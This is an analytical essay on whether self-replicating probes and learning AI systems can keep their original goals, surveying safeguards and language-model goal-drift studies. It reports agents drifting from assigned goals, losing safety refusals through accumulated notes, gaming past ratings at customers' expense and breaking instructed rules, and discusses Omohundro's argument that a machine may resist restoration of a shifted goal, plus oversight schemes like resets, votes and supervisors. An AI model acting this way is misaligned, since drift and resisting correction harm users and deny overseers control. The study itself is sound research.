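In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) addresses the claim, made by Kowald among others, that self-replicating probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the industrial base a probe must carry, and the motives of both the launching civilisation and the machines. He concludes that replicators could spread freely across the galaxy given favourable starting conditions, and that their absence here is only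 weak evidence about how common industrial civilisations are and does not rule out one or a very few such civilisations. But a replicator can spread freely whether or not it still does what its builders wanted, and if machines have motives of their own, selection can act on those too.

### Designs that resist evolution

Natural selection requires machines that multiply, offspring that resemble their parents, and inherited differences among them. A replicator must have the first two, so a builder who wants to prevent evolution has to prevent the inherited differences. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle collect ways to do this. Their machines would not exchange instructions the way living things exchange genes through sex, and the machines' descriptions of themselves could not grow longer. It would be safer still to keep the instructions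 on the builders' own computer and broadcast commands to the machines. That works in a factory, but a probe cannot rely on a broadcast from builders who may no longer exist.

The form of the description also affects what mutations do. A blueprint lists parts and their positions, while a recipe lists steps. An error in a blueprint might move one strut to the wrong place, which probably just weakens the machine. An error in a recipe might change "add three arm segments" to "add four", which could produce a longer arm that works. Von Neumann preferred recipes. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, this suited his hope that machines would evolve, since mutations in a recipe can have effects of any size. For safety, Freitas and Merkle suggest blueprints instead. They would also replace von Neumann's universal constructor with a simpler machine that can build only what it needs.

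The engineer Eric Drexler argued that mechanical replicators would be hard to evolve even without such precautions. Living things descend from ancestors that survived small random changes, so their design tolerates such changes. An engineer can go straight to a design whose parts must fit exactly, which a random change will nearly always break. Drexler concluded that building a machine able to evolve would be a separate and difficult task.

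This is a good reason to expect v to be small, but in a large population it may not be small enough. If 5 in every 10 million copies are altered, v would have to be below about 7 in 100 million to keep the expected number of viable mutants under 0.01. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, asks whether anyone has audited the design against probable mutations. A one-gigabyte description has 8 billion possible single-bit changes, and a builder with enough computing power might simulate them all. It also has 32 billion billion possible pairs of changes, which is probably too many to simulate.

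Brittleness also conflicts with reliability. A probe that must last for thousands of years needs spare parts and fault-tolerant circuits, which also let a mutant survive. The builder can avoid some of the conflict by making the machine repair errors instead of working around them. Memory that restores a flipped bit keeps the next generation from inheriting the error, which it could do if the software merely tolerated the wrong value.

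A builder can also encode the description so that any uncorrected change ruins all of it. The machine would store the description in scrambled form and unscramble it before building anything. With a suitable cipher, flipping one stored bit changes about half the bits of the unscrambled description. The result is random noise, which has practically no chance of describing a working machine. An error-correcting code on top would repair ordinary flips before the unscrambling, so that a single cosmic ray does not end the lineage.

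Scrambling has an advantage over a digest because a mutant with a broken digest checker can start building a faulty offspring, but no machine can build from noise. Scrambling also suits von Neumann's design, in which the description is both copied and used for construction. The copier duplicates the scrambled version, and only the constructor needs the unscrambled one, so an error made after unscrambling can damage one offspring without entering the description that its descendants inherit. This protection ends if a machine starts to pass on the unscrambled version.

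None of these methods helps against construction faults that pass from machine to machine while the description stays intact, like the lathe's loose bearing. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change to DNA. If one of these faults made copying faster, selection could favour it even though every digest matched, so the builder still needs to measure parts against a fixed standard.

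### A counter that limits copying

Another approach is to limit how far any lineage can grow, since mutants may still appear. Ellery takes the idea from telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that cap the ends of chromosomes. A human cell loses 50 to 200 bases of each telomere every time it divides. After about 50 divisions, the telomeres are so short that the cell stops dividing.

Ellery's design attaches a row of blank memory cells to the description. Before building an offspring, the parent removes one cell from its own row, and the offspring starts with the same shortened row. When no cells are left, copying stops. Ellery prefers removing a real component to changing a stored number because a random error could reset the number. With two offspring per generation, a row of 13 cells would limit the population to about 1.6 million.

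The difficulty is that both offspring must start with rows of the same length, so the machine needs another counter to make sure it builds exactly two per generation. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep building offspring without using up its row. Ellery compares this to cancer. Between 85% and 90% of human tumours escape the limit on cell division by making telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres.

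As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts building a third offspring. The virus could set every connection in the machine's neural networks to zero, but metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect them. He therefore suggests a virus that retrains each network to output only its own connection strengths, so that the network would be useless for building.

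The number of cells also limits both how many replicators there can be and how far they can spread, and no extra safeguard can separate these limits. With 24 cells, the population cannot exceed 282 billion, but no lineage can make more than 24 hops. Crossing the galaxy in short hops takes 20,000 cells, and tripling 20,000 times would allow about 10⁹⁵⁴² machines, far too many for the limit to be useful. A generation counter can therefore keep replicators within a small region, such as the Moon, but it cannot both let them cross the galaxy and control their numbers.

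Selection also acts directly against any limit on copying. If the counter that enforces the limit fails once in a billion copies, a population of 282 billion will contain about 282 machines with a failed counter. These mutants have little advantage while the other machines are still multiplying. Once the others reach their limit and stop, only the mutants keep multiplying, without competition for the remaining stars.

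A lineage with two separate safeguards can lose one, carry on normally and lose the other thousands of generations later. This is much more likely than losing both at once. If each safeguard fails once in a billion copies, the chance that both fail in the same copy is one in a billion billion. Over 20,000 successive copies, however, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing, so the lineage loses both with a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. In a population of 282 billion machines with lineages of that length, more than 100 machines on average would have neither safeguard. Many human cancers develop similarly, through several successive mutations. To prevent this, each machine would have to test all its safeguards before every copy and not reproduce if any had failed.

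### Could loyal machines police the mutants?

If a mutant gets past every safeguard, neighbouring machines that still follow the builders' goals may be able to stop it. They could compare its description with the builders' digest, watch its behaviour, and destroy it if necessary. A biologist commenting on the Centauri Dreams article described something similar in a virus that infects bacteria. While dormant inside a bacterium, the virus makes proteins that switch off any new virus of its kind that enters, including defective ones that would otherwise kill the whole culture.

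Mutants are harder to control when they have more room to grow. If they triple each round, the police must destroy two thirds of them per round to stop their numbers rising. In a full galaxy, where each machine leaves one successor on average, mutants with a 1% advantage grow by only 1% per round, so destroying about 1% of them per round is enough.

The police can also send warnings faster than mutants can travel. Radio signals travel ten times as fast as probes that fly at a tenth of light speed, so loyal machines 100 light years away would receive a warning at least 900 years before the mutants arrived. But at the edge of the expansion, there are no loyal machines at the stars ahead to receive a warning.

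A loyal machine with a damaged copy of the digest will mistake every sound neighbour for a mutant. This is like the Nadjs' failure of recognition, except that a safety rule makes the machine attack its own kind. Requiring several machines to agree before destroying another would prevent most such mistakes, but not if they all inherited the same fault.

Policing also takes time and material. A machine that stops policing others can copy itself a little faster, so selection tends to remove policing along with the other safeguards. To prevent this, the machines that still police would have to treat neglect of policing as a mutation too. Another reader compared replicators to tame animals, which stay tame only as long as people keep selecting them for tameness.

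### Selection at the frontier

If nobody can police the frontier, the fastest colonists will eventually dominate it, whatever the first colonists wanted. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this in 1998. He assumed that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists differ in how long they stay at each star, how many ships they launch and how fast those ships fly, and that descendants behave like their ancestors. Colonists at the frontier descend from those who led the expansion earlier, so over many generations the expansion selects for the habits that spread fastest. Hanson expected such colonists to use up local resources quickly to launch more ships, even where slower use would produce more in the long run.

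The time a space probe spends on its mission then becomes a disadvantage. Suppose an unmutated probe flies 10 light years in 100 years and spends 1,000 years at each star, including 100 years of observation before it launches its offspring. Each hop takes 1,100 years. A mutant that skips the observation needs only 1,000. Across 100,000 light years, the mutant's descendants arrive after 10 million years and the unmutated probes after 11 million, when every distant star is already occupied. An error that removes the telescope therefore speeds up copying, rather than merely not slowing it down.

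The builder can reduce this pressure by having each probe launch its offspring before making its observations, so that the mission does not slow the expansion. The telescope still uses material that could have gone into another offspring, but the advantage of dropping it becomes much smaller.

Hanson's argument also depends on inherited differences. Selection cannot act on policy if every machine has exactly the same one, and accurate copying could keep the policy uniform across a single civilisation's probes for a very long time. But if several civilisations sent probes into the galaxy, those probes would differ from the start. A builder might then achieve perfect goal fidelity in every copy and still lose most of the galaxy to another civilisation's faster machines.

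## How a goal can change while every bit stays correct

A probe that learns acts on its experience as well as its description. Suppose two probes have identical descriptions, but one has just left its parent and the other has been mining for a thousand years. Both descriptions match the builders' digest, yet the probes may treat the same object differently. Codes and digests protect the data, but they do not guarantee that a probe that learns will keep its original goal.

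Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that goals could last anyway. Their subject is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought published, they argue that AGI would make three things feasible:

- An institution could preserve a detailed account of its values without losing any information.
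- It could build AI systems that would very probably pursue those values until something outside stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

They argue about what is possible and do not predict that anyone will do it. They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption solid, but are less sure that the AI systems would stay faithful. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could halt all technological and social change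 if it had to. A probe that keeps arriving at unfamiliar stars cannot avoid change so easily.

They also concede that error correction guarantees only that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. It does not prevent a correctly running program from changing the machine, which is what a learning program is meant to do.

### Where a machine keeps its goal

How much this problem matters depends on the machine's design. In a fixed controller, such as Ellery's read-only control networks, the policy never changes, so the same input produces the same action in the first generation and the 20,000th. Protecting such a machine's data also protects its policy, although the policy may still be poorly suited to a new environment.

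A second design learns about the world but keeps its goal in a separate file that learning cannot alter. The file gives each possible outcome x a score U(x), and the machine chooses the action a with the highest expected score:

Σ P(x | a) × U(x)

Here P(x | a) is the machine's estimate of how likely outcome x is if it does a. Experience changes P but not U, so a builder could preserve the goal by storing U with enough redundancy.

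A third design spreads the values throughout the machine's knowledge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think human values are similarly a mixture of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and that AGI's values may be too.

Suppose a probe scores each object as its metal content minus 5 times its warmth, and mines anything that scores above zero. It learned to avoid warm objects because most of the warm ones in its training were inhabited. An inhabited station with a metal content of 3 and a warmth of 1 scores −2, so the probe leaves it alone. The probe then spends centuries near a bright star, where ordinary asteroids are warm too, and its learning rule gradually lowers the weight on warmth from 5 to 1. The same station now scores 2, and the probe mines it. No memory error has occurred, and every update followed the learning rule. The probe failed because the weight on warmth was its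 only protection for inhabited places, and it adjusted that same weight to judge asteroids.

With a separate goal file, the rule against mining inhabited objects would have stayed in place. The probe might still have misjudged whether the station was inhabited, but it could have corrected that mistake with further evidence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doubts that such a file could hold values like those of living things. It argues that an organism's values are mostly implicit, because they come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and that no single scoring function could replace them. Builders who want only photographs of distant planets could probably write a shorter file, but it would be harder to write one that also covers everything a probe must not do on the way.

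### When the concepts change

Even an unalterable goal file has to describe the goal in terms of the machine's model of what the world contains, which *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls its ontology. If the machine replaces that model with a better one, the goal may refer to things that the new model lacks. For example, a machine that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell how well a situation meets the goal, even though the file is intact.

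De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a translation φ that matches each new cell to an old one, or to a mixture of old ones, and a second translation in the other direction. Together, the translations should let the agent use either model to approximate the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a new cell into the old model, predicts the effect of a step to the right and translates the result back, it should get as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. Each new cell then receives the score of the old cell or mixture of cells it matches.

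The table shows the best translation his program found, with the scores it would give for two different goals.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | half 2, half 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of de Blanc's agent is to stand at the right end of the corridor, which was old cell 4, and the translation correctly maps this to new cell 5. If the goal had been old cell 3, it would have been both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor, those positions are cells 3 and 4. The translation favours cell 4, which is wrong if the builder was counting from the left, and the goal file does not record which way the builder counted.

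The probe's rule about asteroids less than 10 kilometres across could fail in the same way. Some small bodies consist of two rocks resting against each other. If each rock is 8 kilometres across, the probe could count them as one 16-kilometre asteroid and leave it alone, or as two 8-kilometre asteroids and mine both. Builders who had thought only about single rocks would not have specified which count to use.

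De Blanc's program also found several different translations, depending on its random starting point, and he kept the best of ten runs. Two probes with identical goal files could therefore adopt different goals if they searched from different starting points. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal by its sensor readings, which don't depend on any model. He rejects this because builders care about the outside world, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors instead of acting on that world.

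Since a machine sometimes has to reinterpret its goal, builders need to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. Forethought suggests three signs of drift. The machine's new aims may plainly contradict the original wording. An earlier version of the machine, given a fair summary of the new aims, may be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the machine's conclusion may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it considered the arguments. A translation that depends on a random starting point shows the third sign. But a machine that always went to cell 4 might show none of these signs, even if the builders had meant cell 3.

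### Learning from success

Language models, AI systems trained mainly on text, already show how ordinary learning can change what a machine does. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents, which are programs that use such a model to carry out tasks over many steps. One agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and recorded the strategies it learned. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds but only 54.4% afterward, when it had access to its notes. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

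The team also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then a new case to handle. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings before, even when it harmed the customer or the company. For example, an agent might offer refunds nobody had asked for because past refunds had coincided with good feedback.

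Changing the weights had similar effects. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe. The team tested two of them every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. Safety declined gradually, so a single check soon after launch would have missed most of the decline.

Notes can also drift when a machine repeatedly condenses them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. A probe's note that small asteroids are "usually easier" might become "better" and eventually "the only ones worth mining". Errors accumulate as they do when a voltage is copied repeatedly without rounding, because each summary is made from the last one and adds its own error. A hash digest cannot detect this drift, because each summary is supposed to differ from the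 text it replaces.

None of these agents kept its values in a file that learning could not affect. The experiments therefore show that drift through learning is a practical problem in current designs, but not whether a better design could avoid it.

### Arguments that exploit a flaw

A machine can also end up pursuing the wrong goal through faulty reasoning. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this objection to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman with an example about hedonium, a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of matter. In the example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure, and one of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a new kind of hedonium that is twice as efficient. But the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that the civilisation's AI systems share, and the new material is optimised for something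 else. The civilisation replaces its hedonium and believes it is still following its original goal.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider arguments that make copies of an AI system disagree or that lead to conclusions earlier versions reject. They suggest that the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and build simple AI systems to keep such an argument away in future. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy. These measures would work against arguments that look suspicious. Dai's example is harder because the argument appears to be about engineering, and a filter with the same flaw would let it through. A majority vote would also fail because the voters would share the flaw, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes.

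A faulty argument is more dangerous to a probe when it concerns the meaning of the mission than when it concerns engineering. The probe can test a new engine design by building the engine and measuring its thrust, but it has no comparable test for a new interpretation of its mission, because the only people who could say what they meant may have died a million years earlier.

Builders may also want their machines to change their minds for good reasons, and a change that the original policy would endorse is not goal drift. Forethought considers it possible that institutions which reflect deeply on philosophy would all end up behaving similarly, whatever values they started with. Only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could then have lasting differences in values.

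### A reason to protect the goal

An intelligent machine might prevent such changes to its goal by itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any machine with a goal has a reason to keep that goal. His example is an agent that loves books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so it should resist the change.

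The argument does not require an instinct for survival, so it is compatible with the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI doesn't value its own survival because it lacks an organism's drive to maintain itself. Omohundro's agent protects its goal only because the goal will guide its later actions. The same reasoning would apply to a probe whose goal is to photograph planets, since a successor with a different goal would take fewer photographs.

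Omohundro's argument explains why a machine would try to keep its goal, but not how it could. The probe that learned to ignore warmth might have been strongly motivated to spare inhabited stations, but it could not have told which of its thousands of small updates would make it stop sparing them. Once the goal has shifted, the machine has the same reason to protect the new one, and may resist an attempt to restore the original.

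Formal results support Omohundro only under strict conditions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that proofs of goal preservation apply to idealised agents. When an AI system changes how it improves itself, any guarantee about the old process has to be checked again, and nobody knows how well such guarantees would hold over long sequences of updates. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent that sometimes fails to choose the best available action can become exponentially more misaligned if it can modify itself. One of its poor choices may be a modification that makes its later choices worse.

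### Trusting a successor

A probe that copies its description unchanged can verify the copy just by comparing digests. Verification is harder when the probe designs a better successor, because it can't predict everything a more capable machine will do. It has to rely on the successor's reasoning in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in 2013 for machines that act only when they can prove that an action is acceptable. If a parent and its successor use the same proof system, T, the parent must prove that whatever T proves is true before it can approve the successor. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

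Let S be the statement "mining this object harms nobody", and suppose T can prove that if T proves S, then S is true. The trouble follows in four steps:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true".
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so. Together these give S, so T proves S as well. T can confirm this whole step for itself.
3. By assumption, if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, S is true. That is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
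4. Since T has proved L, step 2 gives a proof of S.

These steps work for any object, so a parent with complete trust in T could prove that mining any object harms nobody, even if the object is an inhabited station. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that it also applies to a machine's present reasoning, so the machine cannot fully verify its own reasoning even before the change.

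Each parent can get around the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain ends. If each probe redesigned its offspring, a lineage crossing the galaxy in 20,000 short hops would have to start with T₂₀₀₀₀. The subscript would fall by one in each generation, as the number of cells does in Ellery's copy counter.

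According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two new logics that avoid the obstacle.

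Another response is to replace proof with probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that AI has succeeded through statistical learning, and that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than the probabilities it has to assume. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It examines when an agent that maximises its expected score would have no incentive to modify itself.

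The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues assumes that the score depends only on how the agent behaves. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. Both plans have the same expected score, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has to choose its response to every possible situation in one calculation, which would be too large for any real machine. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, the proof must also assume that its separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and present all their results as preliminary sketches.

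The model also treats an agent's memories as part of what it observes. The policy therefore already includes a response to every possible experience, and learning cannot alter it. So even a complete version of the theorem would cover only deliberate changes, not the gradual fall of a learned number from 5 to 1.

### Goal drift in language models

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language-model agents stick to an assigned goal. They had an agent manage a simulated investment fund and instructed it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news reports and emails to press it towards the other aim, without ever telling it to change. They scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less the agent invested in line with its goal than it did without pressure, and ran each test with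 20 random variations.

All four models, released in 2024, drifted to some extent. After 30 rounds of trading under plain instructions to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most reliable model, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), but it sometimes failed to sell stocks it had bought earlier. The other models drifted more as the profit phase grew longer.

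To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

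Newer models did much better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 rounds, except in the older GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and could see its past decisions, several continued the drift. Some could identify the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the tests.

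This result is the most relevant to replicators because a probe might pass its memories to its offspring. An offspring with an undamaged description could then pick up its parent's drift from the record of the parent's actions. However, the effect was different when Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in another setting, a simulated emergency room.

A model can also stop following instructions that conflict with values it acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout, and ran each condition ten times. In one condition, the rule was to skip a security check to save time, but the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule required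 the check and the comments favoured speed, it drifted very little. If a builder gives a machine instructions that conflict with its learned values, the machine could drift from those instructions in the same way.

Agents under no such pressure can stay on course for much longer. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had agents build computer games from scratch, with about 1,000 model calls per game. An AI reviewer judged that 96–100% of the sampled steps still served the task. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter of the work, but every sampled step still served the goal. Nearly all the departures from the plan were sensible adaptations.

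Telling adaptation from drift is easier for a computer game with a written specification than for most goals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no standard criterion for goal drift and that telling it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

These experiments provide very little evidence about replicators that engineers might design to keep a goal. The agents received their goals as written instructions, worked for hours at most, and used models that were not designed to stay unchanged for a million years. Their failures therefore don't show that a purpose-built machine would drift, and they succeeded far too few times to rule drift out. Even if the 240 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks had been identical tests, they would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate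 of up to 1.2% per run. A lineage that crosses the galaxy in short hops can tolerate about 5 failures in 10 million copies. To establish that rate by testing alone, a builder would need about 6 million runs without a failure, and each run would have to be as varied as the thousand years a probe spends at a new star.

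## Ways to hold a learning machine to its first policy

A builder who cannot test a learning machine long enough to trust it could prevent it from learning, or let it learn but leave the important decisions to copies that have learned very little. Ellery and Eiben choose the first approach for their lunar replicator, and Forethought develops the second for an institution run by AI.

### Fixed weights

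Ellery and Eiben's replicator would run on analogue neural networks. Engineers would set the strengths of the networks' connections, called weights, before manufacture. Ellery and Eiben have built a two-neuron network that steers a small robot around obstacles on a desktop. They also looked into circuits that learn during use, but left them out so that the machine's behaviour would stay known and controlled.

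If its weights had been fixed, the probe that learned to ignore warmth would have kept sparing inhabited stations. But it would not have mined ordinary asteroids near the bright star, because they are warm too. If every asteroid there is warm, a probe with fixed weights can't build any offspring.

Even with this design, each network has to be tuned after manufacture, because no two printed circuits come out exactly alike. Ellery and Eiben call this a "quandary" for a machine that must not learn. The parent could tune each network against fixed tests and then lock it. EvoSphere, Eiben's concept for robots that evolve, has a similar stage, in which new robots adapt their behaviour to their bodies in a nursery before they may reproduce. But parts keep changing after the network is locked. If a range finder starts to read 2% low after 500 years, the network cannot compensate, and the probe will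 mine asteroids up to 10.2 kilometres across.

Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machine learn within limits, by building in knowledge that constrains what it learns later. They doubt this would work. They think a builder with partial control is worse off than one with none, because it is easy to mistake partial control for full control. Their warning applies to all the other safeguards in this section that allow some learning. Forethought's approach reduces this problem, because a builder who gives the least power to the machines that have learned the most doesn't need full control over what each machine learns.

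### Resets

A digital machine can return to an earlier, well-tested state as often as its builders like. Suppose the weight on warmth falls steadily from 5 to 1 over 400 years. The inhabited station has a metal content of 3 and a warmth of 1, so the probe would mine it once the weight drops below 3, after 200 years. If the probe resets itself every century, the weight never falls below 4 and the probe never mines the station.

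The reset also erases useful learning. An ordinary asteroid with the same metal content and warmth as the station gets the same score, so the probe never learns to mine the asteroid. Formation Research, which studies how to keep harmful values or regimes from becoming permanent, notes that a restarted system's goals may no longer fit the world. Forethought therefore recommends frequent resets mainly for tasks that need little background knowledge. Frequent resets also make testing easier, since the tests only have to cover the short time between them.

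Experiments with language models give some support for resets. Arike and colleagues tested agents that seemed to imitate their own past behaviour, and Menon and colleagues found that several of their agents picked up drift from another agent's records. A reset would therefore help only if the machine didn't read the record of its past decisions afterwards. A probe should discard that record but keep its maps and measurements.

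Resets keep drift from building up, but something can still go wrong between resets. A lineage that makes 20,000 stops of 1,000 years each, with a reset every century, goes through 200,000 such periods. If one period in a million goes badly wrong, 18% of lineages will have at least one bad period. The damage to the machine's values lasts a century at most, as long as its offspring also start from the original state.

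### Starting the original

Resetting a machine in the middle of a long task can be impractical. For hard decisions, Forethought suggests starting a separate, unused copy of the original mind and asking it to judge.

Suppose a probe finds a cold object 6 kilometres across, containing a computer that runs simulated minds whose ancestors were living people. The probe's builders prohibited mining inhabited objects, but never considered minds without bodies.

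A probe with a fixed rule checks for the signs of life its builders listed, such as warmth, air and movement. It finds none and mines the body. Every probe with this rule would do the same, so the behaviour is predictable, but the builders probably wouldn't have wanted it.

If a probe uses learned judgement, its decisions depend on its history. After finding 40 abandoned machines that were all good sources of metal, it may treat the next one it finds as a source of metal too. Another probe with the same description may leave that machine alone because it has exchanged signals with machine minds before.

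A freshly started original has seen no abandoned machines. It might reason that the builders protected inhabited places for the sake of the minds in them, and that these minds count too. Forethought compares this method with writing. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they did not foresee, and the text records too little of their thinking to settle such questions. A stored mind could answer new questions, especially if it had discussed many borderline cases with the builders before launch.

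The stored mind could be an AI system or an emulation (a digital copy of a human brain). Forethought expects builders to have more control over a purpose-built AI than over an emulation. Copies of a human might conflict because each would want its own happiness, and human values also change in ways that don't help the institution.

The main weakness of a fresh original is that it knows only what the probe tells it. If the probe describes the body as "scrap electronics, similar to 40 earlier finds", the original may approve the mining. A digest can show that nobody has altered the sensor data, but not that the probe chose a fair sample of it. The original may also have to learn a lot about a changed world before it can judge the case, and that learning could shift its values too.

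Starting an original each time would be too slow for everyday decisions. Forethought suggests that ordinary machines could instead try to do what the original would recommend. A machine with this aim has a reason to ask when it is unsure, whereas one with its own slightly different values might act on them without asking. Supervisors can also check it more easily, by comparing its predictions with the original's answers. If it predicts 1,000 answers without an error, they can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar cases wrong.

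This arrangement makes the original a single point of failure, because a mistake in its interpretation would affect every machine that relies on it. Forethought proposes using several originals and settling their disagreements before the other machines act.

### Different briefings and majority votes

To reduce the effect of a one-sided briefing, the probe could start several originals and present the evidence to each in a different order. One might hear about the 40 abandoned machines first, and another about the electrical activity inside the computer. Some originals could also suggest how to brief the others before they all discuss the case. If they still disagree, the probe can leave the asteroid alone, losing its material but avoiding the risk of killing the inhabitants.

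The briefings must differ because identical digital copies that receive identical information and use no random numbers will all give the same answer, so a vote among them provides no more evidence than asking one. Copies with slightly different backgrounds can outvote a member that has drifted at random, but they cannot correct a bias they all share.

The table gives the chance that a majority makes the wrong decision in three hypothetical cases. In the first, each copy independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. The second adds a shared flaw that misleads every copy in 1% of decisions. In the third, the copies receive a false argument that has a 60% chance of convincing each one.

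| Copies voting | Random errors only | Random errors and a shared flaw | A persuasive false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 75% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% | 83% |

Voting almost eliminates the random errors, but the risk from the shared flaw stays at 1% however many copies vote. Shared failures limit the benefit of spare parts in the same way. With the false argument, more voters make the result worse, because a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single copy.

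The probe can do better if it requires all 21 copies to agree before it does anything irreversible. The false argument would then succeed only about once in 46,000 times. But if each copy also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless asteroid, the probe will leave 89% of harmless asteroids alone. That loss is acceptable if the probe uses this procedure only for unusual objects. Requiring unanimity still doesn't protect against a flaw that misleads every copy.

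### Supervisors that have seen less

Some tasks need centuries of accumulated knowledge, so a machine doing them cannot reset often or explain everything to an original. For such tasks, Forethought proposes supervisors that are copies of the same mind but have spent much less time on the task. In research, for example, a copy that has studied a subject in depth would need the supervisors' approval for each new insight or design.

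The supervisors do not have to understand the work as well as the researcher. They may be unable to tell a good drill from a slightly better one, but they can refuse a plan to test a drill on an inhabited station. Forethought aims for them to stop catastrophic actions even if they miss smaller mistakes.

A supervisor is less likely to drift because it sees less, but this also makes it harder for it to detect a clever deception or an honest error. It might approve a new engine without noticing that the exhaust would hit an inhabited moon. If it rejects everything it doesn't fully understand, the probe will make little progress.

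Supervisors can also drift when they examine an argument that has misled another machine. Forethought proposes using several supervisors, so that if a few remain unaffected and raise the alarm, the probe can reset every supervisor and the machine they supervise.

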